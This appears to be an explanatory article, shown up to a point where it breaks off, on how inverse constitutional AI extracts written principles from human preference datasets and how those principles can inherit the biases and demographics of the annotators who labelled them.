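# How principles extracted from preference data inherit the biases of the people who labelled it

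## Preference data, constitutions and what it means to inherit a bias

Most chatbot developers tune their language models on preference data, in which a person has read two responses to the same prompt and picked the better one. This data is hard to interpret because a dataset can hold a hundred thousand choices with no reasons attached. Since 2024, researchers have tried to turn such datasets into short lists of written principles, called constitutions, and some hope to use these to train or judge other models. But the principles describe the choices of particular people who worked under particular instructions, so whatever those people favoured, for good reasons or bad, can become a written rule for everyone.

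### A pairwise preference, and what developers do with it

A pairwise preference consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person chose. The people who provide the labels are called annotators, and a dataset's annotators together form its annotator pool.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) includes a short example from the HelpSteer2 dataset. The prompt is "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Response 1 is an apology, the remark "I don't speak whatever language that is", a request to rephrase in English and an offer of help. Response 2 is more than twice as long. It opens with an offer of "positive, respectful, and ethical conversations", followed by a statement that "flurk" and "glooben" need explaining, a request for context and a promise of help once the question is clearer. The annotator chose Response 2.

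The annotator's written reasons, which HelpSteer2 includes, were that Response 1 was "a little snarky" and that the request for English seemed dismissive. Someone who had only the label might guess instead that the annotator liked the fuller answer. Bell and colleagues conclude that labels underdetermine principles, meaning that several unrelated rules fit the same choice. More pairs help only if the rules favour different responses in some of them. A dataset can separate "prefer the longer response" from "prefer the more courteous response" only if it contains pairs in which the longer response is less courteous, and these may be uncommon because long responses are often courteous.

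Developers use such labels in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, which assigns each response a number $r$. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A response that scores one point higher than another then has a predicted 73% chance of being chosen over it. Developers next tune the language model to produce responses with high rewards. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and tunes the language model directly on the recorded choices.

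The other use of preference data is to rank models by how often people prefer their answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) converts its annotators' choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and equates each point of reward with about 174 Elo points. Because the two scales are interchangeable, a quirk that many annotators share will raise the scores of responses that cater to it, both in training and on the leaderboard.

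### Constitutional AI and its inversion

In constitutional AI, people write the principles first. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, a model revises responses using excerpts from the constitution, and developers train it on the revised versions. The second is reinforcement learning, in which feedback from a model that applies the constitution replaces human preference labels. Anthropic aligns its Claude models this way. The principles are ordinary sentences. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them, started from 21 seed statements. One was "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." Another, likely to divide people, was "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities."

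Inverse constitutional AI (ICAI) reverses constitutional AI by deriving principles from preference labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a compression problem, where the goal is to find a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original labels as possible. The algorithm prompts a language model to suggest principles that would explain individual choices, then keeps the ones that predict labels across the dataset.

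A constitution of ten sentences gives an auditor a readable summary of ten thousand pairs, which are too many to read. Some of the constitutions that Findeis and colleagues extracted from one dataset included a preference for verbose or redundant responses, which the annotators probably never consciously followed. A constitution can also be used to label new pairs, so that a few dozen human judgements take the place of thousands. It can describe the preferences of a group or even one person. The same researchers extracted separate constitutions for two users of a public comparison site, who had given 9 and 12 labels. Each constitution helped a model predict the choices of its own user but worked poorly for the other. However, the researchers had picked two people with different preferences and had too few labels to hold any back for testing.

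Many people in the field would accept the contrast Beltoft and colleagues draw between preference data, which leave values unstated and inherit the biases of whoever supplied the comparisons, and a constitution, which people can read, cite and argue with. An induced principle, one extracted from preference data, has features of both. People can read it as they would a constitution, but its content comes from the comparisons. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that an extracted constitution may pick up harmful biases and carry them into later uses, and they answer that users can inspect and edit the principles. That helps when a principle looks wrong as written, but "Select the response that gives more detail" looks harmless, and users can't tell from the wording whose preferences it reflects.

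### What counts as an inherited bias

An inherited bias is a feature of an induced principle that would have been different if other people, or the same people under different instructions, had labelled the same pairs. To test for one, researchers would keep the prompts, the responses and the language models that extract the principles the same, but replace the annotators or rewrite their guidelines, collect new labels, and extract the principles again. Any features that change by more than the variation between repeated runs were inherited. The rest came from broad agreement among people, the available responses, or the tendencies of the language model that worded the principles.

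The definition doesn't require anyone to know the correct label. A principle in favour of factual accuracy would remain under most changes of annotator, so it is not an inherited bias even though it came from labels. An inherited bias isn't necessarily bad. Nurses would probably produce different principles about medical advice than students would, and one might well prefer the nurses' version. The definition misses any weakness that every possible pool of annotators shares under every instruction, because that weakness would never show up as a difference.

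Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings of 21 language models from people around the world and examined how the models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with its overall rank, one model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven places among participants in Asia. The researchers also simulated panels of 100 people who choose one model for everybody. Panels of men chose models that served the US population worse than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of white participants chose models that served the population slightly better on average but served non-white participants worse.

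These participants wrote their own prompts, so some of their disagreement may have come from judging different material. Kirk and colleagues balanced the types of conversation to limit this, and they still found disagreement within clusters of near-identical prompts such as "Does God exist?" This seems enough to show that the choice of annotators affects labels and rankings, but it doesn't show that the principles extracted from those labels would differ. Most research on annotators' demographics doesn't show this either.

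The evidence on principles is cruder. Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a human-labelled dataset and extracted a constitution from 65 of the reversed pairs. On unseen reversed pairs, a language model given that constitution agreed with 66% of the labels, compared with 27% for a model without it. So extracted principles can carry preferences opposed to the language model's own. But no real group of annotators disagrees with another on every pair, so the result gives little idea of how much an ordinary change of annotators would matter.

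### Three things that people call bias

A pool of annotators can lean towards one group's values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular reply about healing and time. Neither group is mistaken. If nearly all the annotators are secular, the extracted principle will probably favour secular consolation, and religious users will get a rule they had little part in making.

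A preference for style over substance is different, because annotators would probably admit the mistake if they checked the answers. Findeis and colleagues cite studies in which people favoured assertive or grammatical answers over true ones. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that "lying isn't helpful", but the annotators still often preferred responses with broken web links.

Not every preference about style is an error of this kind. A taste for long answers becomes a bias towards style only where it outweighs something like truth. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reproduces a pair of responses about recipes for five blue cocktails. One annotator preferred the response that went straight to the ingredients, and another preferred the one with a chatty introduction. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreements in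 two datasets and found that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt played a part in more than 75% of them.

Preference labels can also reflect how the question was put to annotators. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators no option to call two valid responses equally good, and told them to prefer the shorter one when everything else was tied. A principle favouring brevity extracted from those labels might reflect that instruction rather than anyone's taste. The order of presentation may also matter. These annotators favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, although Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

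These distinctions matter because the same principle, such as "select the more concise response", could come from any of the three, and the remedies differ. Recruiting a broader pool of annotators would help if the principle reflects one group's taste, but not if it comes from a guideline that every annotator follows.

### The datasets that recur

Seven datasets supply most of the evidence on these questions.

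- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset from 2022. US crowdworkers from the online platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork labelled it, using their own idea of "helpful"; Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data at one stage. For the harmlessness part, annotators picked the more harmful response, and the dataset treats the other one as preferred.
- Chatbot Arena is a public website whose visitors type their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. Researchers mostly work with releases of 33,000 and 55,000 votes.
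- AlpacaEval contains 648 pairs, and four human annotators labelled each of them.
- PRISM contains ratings from people whom Kirk and colleagues recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They signed up 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, of whom 1,396 appear in the conversation data, and deliberately gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good. Researchers convert the ratings into pairs.
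- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could also declare a tie.
- HelpSteer2 comes from the chip company NVIDIA. The contractor Scale AI had three to five annotators judge each pair under detailed written guidelines.
- Community Alignment is a dataset from Meta. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among four responses at a time. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

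The seven datasets differ in how well they suit the experiment used to define inherited bias. HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, so any comparison between groups of annotators also compares different sets of prompts. In AlpacaEval, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, several people labelled the same pair of responses. Community Alignment has labels from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it the best of the seven for comparing groups on the same prompts.

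### The path a bias takes

Bias enters through the choice of annotators, since different people give different labels. It also enters through the instructions they receive and the choice of models whose responses they see. Annotators can't choose a religious reply to a grieving user, for example, if none of the models offers one. When several people label the same pair, the dataset's makers usually combine the labels into a single verdict, which may erase the minority's view.

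Language models do much of the remaining work. A proposing model reads labelled pairs and suggests principles, and a voting model applies each principle to each pair. An executor, which may be another language model or a simple rule such as majority vote, turns the votes into a decision. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that a language-model executor and a majority vote agreed on only 73% of pairs when given the same principles. So some of what looks like the annotators' bias may come from the models that extracted or applied the principles. Finally, developers train a system on the constitution or use it to rank other systems, so the preferences of perhaps a few hundred annotators affect people who took no part in the labelling.

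## How inverse constitutional AI turns labelled pairs into principles

Inverse constitutional AI uses the labels twice, once when a language model guesses the reasons for individual choices and again when the algorithm checks those guesses against the whole dataset. One annotator's bias can easily end up in the guesses, but it passes the check only if other annotators share it.

### What the algorithm is trying to find

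Findeis and colleagues define the goal as the constitution $c$ that solves

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \operatorname{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n$$

where $p_o$ stands for the original labels and $p_M(c)$ for the labels that a language model $M$ gives to the same pairs when it follows $c$. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. The limit $n$ on the number of principles was five in most of the experiments. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

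This formula does not account for whether a label is correct. If the annotators are biased towards long answers, it rewards a constitution as much for reproducing that bias as for reproducing their dislike of insults.

The formula depends on the choice of $M$. A model that already prefers polite responses will match the annotators' choices about politeness without a constitution, so the best constitution for that model would use its few sentences for something else. Taken strictly, the formula therefore produces a list of corrections to one particular model rather than a summary of what annotators value. In practice, the algorithm follows the formula less strictly, because it scores each principle by that principle's own votes, regardless of what the model would have chosen without it.

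Because unrelated rules can fit the same choices, Findeis and colleagues warn against inferring much from what a constitution leaves out. The dataset may contain harmful biases even if the constitution extracted from it contains no harmful principles.

### From single choices to candidate principles

The algorithm has five steps: propose, cluster, sample, test and filter. In the first step, a model is given one pair at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and has to suggest the most likely rules behind that choice. Each rule must be ten words or fewer and start with "Select the response that...". The model gets no information about who the annotator was or what instructions they had.

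Any label can produce a candidate, however odd the annotator's reasons, so this step filters out almost nothing. It can still miss a bias that shows up only across many pairs, because such a pattern is hard to spot in a single pair. The word limit also leaves little room for conditions. "Offer religious comfort, but only to users who have mentioned their faith" is already twelve words, and a proposing model would have to shorten it to something cruder.

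Findeis and colleagues run two prompts on every pair. The first is neutral, while the second tells the model that the annotator was trying to find bad responses and asks for rules that select for a bad trait. The claim about the annotator was usually false, but they included it because in early trials a single prompt did not reliably produce both favourable and unfavourable explanations. This wording matters for finding biases, because without the second prompt a preference for padding might well appear in the constitution as a preference for thoroughness, which few readers would object to.

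A thousand pairs can yield several thousand suggestions, many of them nearly identical. The second step converts each suggestion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences of similar meaning close together. It then groups neighbouring suggestions using k-means, a standard clustering method. The third step picks one suggestion at random from each group.

These two steps discard how often each idea came up. If "gives more detail" came from half the pairs and "mentions prayer" from only one, each may still go forward as a single candidate, which helps unusual preferences. But the user fixes the number of groups in advance. With too few groups, "mentions prayer" could share one with "offers comfort" and not be drawn. Findeis and colleagues found that setting the number too low may keep good principles from being tested.

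The random draw can also select poor principles. When Henneking and Beger (2025) ran the algorithm for *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, the candidates included "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq," which is a hot sauce. A principle like this fits only one conversation, and if it is drawn, it takes the place of a more useful one from the same group.

### How the labels choose among the candidates

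In the fourth step, a voting model receives a pair without its label, along with several candidate principles. For each principle, it votes for A or B, or answers "None" if the principle doesn't apply. Findeis and colleagues forbid ties and tell the model to vote even when it is unsure. The algorithm then compares the votes with the annotators' labels and counts how often each principle was correct, incorrect or irrelevant.

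The final step discards every principle that does not help to reproduce the labels, and by default every principle that applies to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$. For a principle with coverage $k$ and accuracy $a$ on a dataset of $N$ pairs, this score is

$$Nka - Nk(1-a) = Nk(2a-1)$$

The score favours weak preferences that apply almost everywhere over strong ones that apply occasionally. Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 pairs, "gives more detail" applies to 900 and matches the annotators' choice in 56% of them. It is right 504 times and wrong 396 times, for a score of 108. A principle that applies to 120 pairs and is right in 90% of them scores only 96. A principle about comforting religious users might match the annotators' choice in 28 of the 30 pairs it applies to, and the algorithm would still discard it for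 low coverage.

By the same arithmetic, a bias is more likely to enter the constitution when the annotators who share it produced many of the labels. In HH-RLHF, where about 20 people at one stage produced 80% of the data, each of them accounts for roughly 40 labels in every 1,000. If one of them always follows some quirk and everyone else is indifferent to it, the matching principle scores about 40 at most and would probably lose to broader principles. If five of them share the quirk, the principle could score 200 and rank first. The filter therefore removes individual quirks from a large pool, but it gives much weaker protection when a few people produce most of the labels.

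This is probably one reason the method finds biases of style more readily than social ones. Findeis and colleagues saw no direct evidence of biases about gender or minorities in their constitutions, which they attribute to small datasets and the focus on broadly applicable principles. Social and cultural biases often affect only a small subset of pairs, where other explanations may fit the same labels. They suggest using more data, generating more candidate principles for each pair, and looking beyond the top-ranked principles for ones that predict particular subsets well.

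Ranking each principle separately can also fill the list with near-duplicates. An optional extra round of clustering reduces this. When Clifford and colleagues reran the method, they instead built the constitution one principle at a time, always adding the one that most improved how well a majority vote of the whole list matched the training labels. This favours principles that correct the errors of those already on the list, which should give narrower preferences a better chance of being included.

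### Tests with known rules

Findeis and colleagues built three synthetic datasets to test whether the algorithm could recover known rules. Each had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. The "orthogonal" dataset used rules on which neither people nor language models should have strong views: cats over dogs, one colour of T-shirt over another, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. In one pair, the preferred response is a story about a cat that knocks over a stack of plates during hide and seek, and the rejected response is about a dog that drags its owner after a squirrel. The "aligned" dataset preferred truthful, helpful and polite answers. The "unaligned" dataset used the same pairs as the aligned one, with every label reversed.

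The table below gives average agreement over six runs, along with the AlpacaEval results. The default judge is the same language model, told to pick the better response but given no constitution.

| Labels | Model that judged | Default judge | Judge with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, orthogonal | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Synthetic, aligned | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| Synthetic, unaligned | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% |
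| AlpacaEval, original | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed, larger sample | GPT-4o | 34% | 61% |

The constitutions generated from synthetic data often came close to the real rules. One from the unaligned data included "Select the response that provides incorrect details about the US capital." Those from the orthogonal data included the preferences for cats and lemon ice cream, but they also favoured blue T-shirts, although Findeis and colleagues describe the rule as green over blue. The labels almost certainly favoured blue, because the best constitution reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, which it could hardly have done with all ten T-shirt pairs the wrong way round. This looks like a mistake in the description of the data, and it illustrates the method's purpose, since anyone who read the constitution could catch it.

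Short lists of principles also left out rules in the orthogonal data. Agreement was only 52% with a limit of one principle, and rose to 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. The algorithm needed five principles to capture three very simple rules reliably, partly because it wrote more than one principle for the same rule. Real annotators have many more than three preferences, so a constitution of five principles will omit most of them.

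These tests were easy because each rule had its own set of pairs and the researchers measured agreement on the same 30 pairs they had used to extract the constitution.

### Why reversed labels are informative

For AlpacaEval, Findeis and colleagues labelled each pair with the majority choice of its four annotators, breaking ties at random. In each run, they extracted a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. On the original labels, the constitution made GPT-4o slightly worse at predicting what people chose.

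That result is hard to interpret because developers had already trained GPT-4o on human preferences much like these, so its choices would match most of the labels whatever the constitution contained. An auditor couldn't tell from the result whether the principles had inherited anything from the annotators.

Reversing the labels removes this problem. The model's own preferences now conflict with the labels, so agreement above 50% has to come from the constitution, which makes the rise from 27% to 66% informative. The larger test, with 324 pairs each for extraction and testing, gave a smaller rise, from 34% to 61%. Findeis and colleagues also fine-tuned a small reward model on the same reversed labels, and it reached only 38% in the smaller test and 50% in the larger one.

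The results depended heavily on which model applied the constitution. In the smaller test, GPT-3.5-Turbo received the same constitutions as GPT-4o, with principles such as "Select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical logic", but agreed with just 39% of the reversed labels. It mostly kept choosing the better response, so even a bias written plainly into a constitution can have little effect on some models. With one of these constitutions, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku agreed with 59% and 60% of the reversed labels, compared with 70% for GPT-4o.

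The reversed test is weaker evidence that the principles convey specific content. Every label in it is wrong by the model's standards, so a judge only needs the instruction to pick the response it would normally reject. When Findeis and colleagues inverted the default judge's answers, the results agreed with 72% of the reversed labels, more than when the judge used the constitutions. They suspect that a few contrary principles may push a model into an "opposite persona" that makes contrary choices even where no principle applies. If so, much of the gain came from the general direction of the principles and not from what each one specified. The orthogonal test is better evidence, since no single attitude would make a model favour both cats and lemon ice cream, but its pairs were far simpler than real ones.

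Individual principles should also be read with caution. One constitution for the original AlpacaEval labels favoured "consistent category naming", and one for the reversed labels favoured responses that maintain "consistency in classification". The annotators can hardly have preferred both consistency and its opposite, so chance is the likelier explanation. A principle that applies to ten pairs and has no connection with the labels will match eight or more of them about 5% of the time, so quite a few such principles would pass if a few hundred candidates were tested. With 65 pairs, a principle has to apply to only seven to clear the 10% threshold for coverage.

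The obvious way to catch such accidents is to repeat the run. Findeis and colleagues put the cost of their main AlpacaEval experiments at about $2.20 per run. Agreement with the reversed labels varied between 54% and 72% over six runs with GPT-4o, so comparing two annotator pools using only one constitution from each would be nearly worthless.

Inverse Constitutional AI also tests its method on the two halves of HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged either helpfulness or harmlessness. It extracts constitutions from 100 pairs in each half and tests them on 1,000 others. All the harmlessness constitutions contained principles against promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness ones often concerned tone and engagement with the user. Each type beat the default judge on its own half and did poorly on the other. Judging by different criteria is closer to how annotators ordinarily differ than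 fully reversing the labels is. However, the two halves also contain different prompts, including many in the harmlessness half that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, so the contrast can't be attributed entirely to the annotators' aims.

### What happens without the test

Findeis and colleagues removed or changed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. The table shows average agreement over six runs, with GPT-3.5-Turbo for the synthetic data and GPT-4o for AlpacaEval.

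| Version of the algorithm | Orthogonal | Aligned | Unaligned | AlpacaEval, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 87% | 92% | 84% | 66% |
| One neutral prompt | 82% | 89% | 63% | 66% |
| Five pairs in each prompt | 83% | 98% | 69% | 72% |
| No removal of duplicates | 80% | 94% | 84% | 70% |
| No testing or filtering | 52% | 69% | 31% | 41% |

Without testing and filtering, the algorithm picks its principles at random from the clusters. Removing these steps did by far the most damage, and the judge did worse than chance on both sets of reversed labels. The proposing model had seen the labels and suggested reasons for them, but its suggestions alone did not overcome the judge's own preferences. The annotators' preferences entered the constitution mostly through the testing of each principle against all the labels.

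The drop may exaggerate how poor the raw candidate principles are. One of the two prompts always asks for bad traits, so when annotators chose good responses, many candidates will favour the responses they rejected, and only the test can remove those candidates. That would explain why agreement fell even on the aligned data, where the default judge scored 100% with no constitution.

The other changes had mixed effects. The single neutral prompt hurt results most on the unaligned labels, which fits the idea that a model needs some encouragement to propose unflattering rules, although those results varied widely between runs. Keeping duplicates slightly raised agreement on the reversed AlpacaEval labels. Findeis and colleagues think that repeating a principle may help overcome a model's resistance to it. If so, a constitution that states a bias three times in different words could have more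 influence than one that states it once.

All these experiments used models from 2024, and the gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o suggests that the results depend heavily on how well a model follows rules that conflict with its default behaviour. Better models have not clearly solved the other problems. Clifford and colleagues reran the method in 2026 with six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4-mini, on PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. The constitutions reproduced 64.5% of unseen labels on average. Many of the candidate principles applied to almost no pairs, and the broader ones tended to be vague, so their effect depends on how the model applying them interprets them. A version called ICAI+, which refines the principles, raised the average by only about one percentage point.

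### Other ways to extract principles

Kostolansky (2024) independently arrived at the same idea and name in the MIT master's thesis *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The thesis gives three reasons for wanting to know which principles a dataset really represents: annotators are subjective, they make mistakes, and their instructions are ambiguous.

Kostolansky's method clusters preference pairs before proposing principles. It embeds whole pairs, groups similar ones, uses a language model to propose a principle that explains each group, and checks that principle on unseen pairs. In theory this suits the study of bias, because a model that sees many related choices at once should more easily identify what they share. Kostolansky tried the method on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and on 10,000 pairs relabelled according to two hand-written principles, one about being ethical, polite and friendly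 and the other about being wise and helpful.

The thesis concludes that the approach failed to extract a constitution because the clusters followed conversation topics rather than preferences. For example, questions about ransomware would be grouped together whether annotators had chosen the more cautious answer or the more helpful one. A principle written for such a cluster would mix different people's reasons. Findeis and colleagues doubt that more emphasis on clustering would help, because removing duplicates changed their own results very little.

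In their first revision, Henneking and Beger kept the order of the original algorithm, but rewrote the prompt to ask for more general principles and replaced the random draw with the candidate nearest the centre of each cluster. In their second, they went back to clustering pairs, but grouped them by the difference between the two responses to try to avoid the problem of topics. They embedded each response separately for content, style and sentiment, and subtracted one response's embeddings from the other's. They then selected groups of three pairs with similar differences and asked for principles that explain all three. On synthetic data, at least two of the three pairs in each of the top five groups came from the same underlying rule.

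They compared the versions on three datasets. For the synthetic one, GPT-4o rewrote harmful responses according to five known principles. The second contained only UltraFeedback pairs whose GPT-4 ratings differed by at least two points out of five. The third was an unfiltered sample from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. As a control, they also used an irrelevant constitution about things like cats and dogs.

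| Constitution | Synthetic | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 62.5% | 46.95% | 56.6% |
| Original algorithm | 92.0% | 71.2% | 60.65% |
| First revision | 94.0% | 73.8% | 60.55% |
| Second revision | 93.0% | 76.2% | 60.75% |

Henneking and Beger describe these as improvements in all three settings, but only the UltraFeedback gain is large enough to take seriously. The synthetic test set had 50 pairs, so the gain of two percentage points there is one pair. On HH-RLHF, the gain of 0.1 points is half a pair out of 500, and every version did only about four points better than the constitution about cats and dogs. The one clear improvement therefore came on labels from a language model, after the researchers had removed the close calls. The revisions made no measurable difference on human-labelled pairs with subtle differences, where most disagreement between annotators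 would show up.

The synthetic data also made it possible to compare the extracted constitutions with the true one. An LLM judge rated the similarity at 5.0 out of 10 for the original algorithm and 5.4 for the second revision. But the judge gave only 5.8 when it compared the true constitution with itself, so these scores are a poor guide to similarity.

Adding ratings to the prompt is a simpler change that looks more promising. When Henneking and Beger added the UltraFeedback ratings to the prompt for their first revision and changed nothing else, agreement rose from 73.8% to 76.8%, slightly above the second revision. An ordinary label doesn't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. Ratings would let the proposing model concentrate on choices the annotators felt strongly about, though people may use a rating scale differently, which could introduce another bias.

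Prompting for general principles and using a rule that picks the most typical candidate should both get rid of the hot sauce principle. But these revisions also make unusual preferences less likely to reach the vote, which is a drawback for anyone interested in minority preferences.

In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) try to collect more reasons for each choice. Several language-model personas debate why one response might have been preferred to the other, and the method derives principles from their competing explanations. An LLM judge or a decision tree (an explicit sequence of yes-or-no questions) then uses the principles to predict choices. On MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, two collections of preferences about creative work, Kingslin and colleagues report better average predictions than earlier principle-based methods or prompting a model to deliberate. LLM judges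 also preferred the resulting constitutions.

Using personas to suggest reasons should help with choices that have several plausible explanations, since a single pass may settle on the most obvious one. But the method is "democratic" only in a limited sense. The personas add possible reasons, but the labels still come from the original annotators, so people outside that pool get no vote. A persona may also supply a reason that no annotator had, and checking it against the labels would remove it only if it predicted them badly.

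## How annotators' demographics affect their labels

Demographic groups of annotators give different labels on average, but most of the measured differences are modest, and people within a group disagree a great deal. Most studies also collected ratings of single responses, and two groups can rate responses differently but still choose the same one from a pair. Demographics can still affect induced principles because a constitution summarises thousands of labels, so a difference too small to predict one person's choice can determine whether a principle is included.

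### Who the annotators were

Developers published their most detailed descriptions of annotators between 2020 and 2022. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper, justifies describing them by arguing that where annotators might disagree about what a model should do, they should include members of the groups it will affect. In a voluntary survey, 21 of the paper's annotators reported a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American.

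OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, relied on about 40 contractors. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), 19 of them answered an anonymous survey. About 53% of respondents identified as Southeast Asian and 32% as White, with the option to pick more than one ethnicity. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. These percentages are only a rough guide to the whole group, because more than half of the contractors didn't answer and the sample is so small that 17% is three people.

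"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about. OpenAI also tested how often applicants agreed with its researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement on flagging sensitive text and on comparing responses. This kind of screening can produce a pool that looks diverse but whose members make similar judgments, because applicants who disagree with the researchers are more likely to fail.

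*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that 68% of HH-RLHF's annotators were White, that men and women were about equally represented, and that 10% identified as LGBTQ+. Around 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

These figures give each group's share of the annotators, which may differ from its share of the labels. Bai and colleagues sent the survey to about 30 regular workers and to a second group who mostly tried to provoke harmful responses. Since a few prolific annotators produced most of the data at one stage, White annotators could have supplied far more or far less than 68% of the labels. Even among the regular workers, the half from Mechanical Turk usually accounted for 80–85% of a week's comparisons. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can connect its answers to particular labels. Researchers have extracted several constitutions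 from HH-RLHF, but they can't check whether the labels from men and women, for instance, would have produced different ones.

Another group of Anthropic's crowdworkers shows that such a pool can match the public on one characteristic but not another. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 Americans, mostly from Mechanical Turk, who attacked models to find their weaknesses. They were 79% White, close to the census figure of about 76%, but 66% had a college degree, twice the national share.

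PRISM and Community Alignment were designed to draw on a more representative range of annotators. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a pseudonymous profile that included the annotator's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and country. They recruited at least 300 people in each of the UK and the US, with samples chosen to match census data on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. They acknowledge that their participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

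Community Alignment covers only five countries, but Zhang and colleagues balanced the sample in each one on age, gender and ethnicity. This probably gives it the best composition of any large preference dataset, although other characteristics may still be unbalanced. For example, if the reply annotators prefer for a grieving user depends on how devout they are, a pool with the right mix of ages and genders may still under-represent devout people.

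### What developers stopped publishing

Chalkidis audited the public documentation for six families of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The audit covers releases up to GPT-5 in August 2025 and asks ten questions of each family, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators. Only the 2022 papers on InstructGPT and HH-RLHF gave demographics. (Chalkidis treats InstructGPT's figures as the places where annotators lived, but the original survey asked about ethnicity and nationality.)

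Later documents disclosed much less about annotators. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023 and described how it screened some of its annotators, but did not disclose how many there were or their backgrounds. Anthropic's report on Claude 3 says the company works with several data work platforms, which hire and manage the workers. For an earlier Google chatbot, *LaMDA* (2022) had included tables of the annotators' age, ethnicity and education, which showed that 41% of the US safety annotators were White and 27% Black. Google's first Gemini report says only that some data collection efforts take diversity into account.

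Xu and colleagues summarise the audit as showing that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. That seems fair, although the earlier reporting consisted of a few papers with small surveys, and companies may still collect the information privately. Commercial secrecy is an obvious explanation. Chalkidis suggests others: newer reports focus on new capabilities, the methods for collecting human feedback may not have changed enough to be worth describing, and models now generate much of the feedback. Annotators' demographics would influence model-generated feedback less directly, through what the models had learned from earlier human labels.

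Academic papers, by contrast, have come to report more about their annotators, though they started from a very low level. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers at the main computational linguistics conferences. The table shows how many task descriptions included each kind of information about the annotators.

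| Information reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The true rates may be even lower, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers whose titles or abstracts emphasised human annotation. They also found that papers document annotation less fully when people evaluate model outputs, which is closer to preference labelling, than when they build a dataset. Researchers therefore cannot check most existing labels for demographic bias.

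### Differences between groups

Two datasets from 2023 helped establish that annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. Pei and Jurgens used POPQUORN to show that demographic variables influence how offensive annotators find a text. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues recruited a wide range of people to judge the safety of conversations with AI, and treated their disagreements as information rather than error. Annotators in both judged one text or conversation at a time, so neither dataset directly shows how demographic groups choose between two responses.

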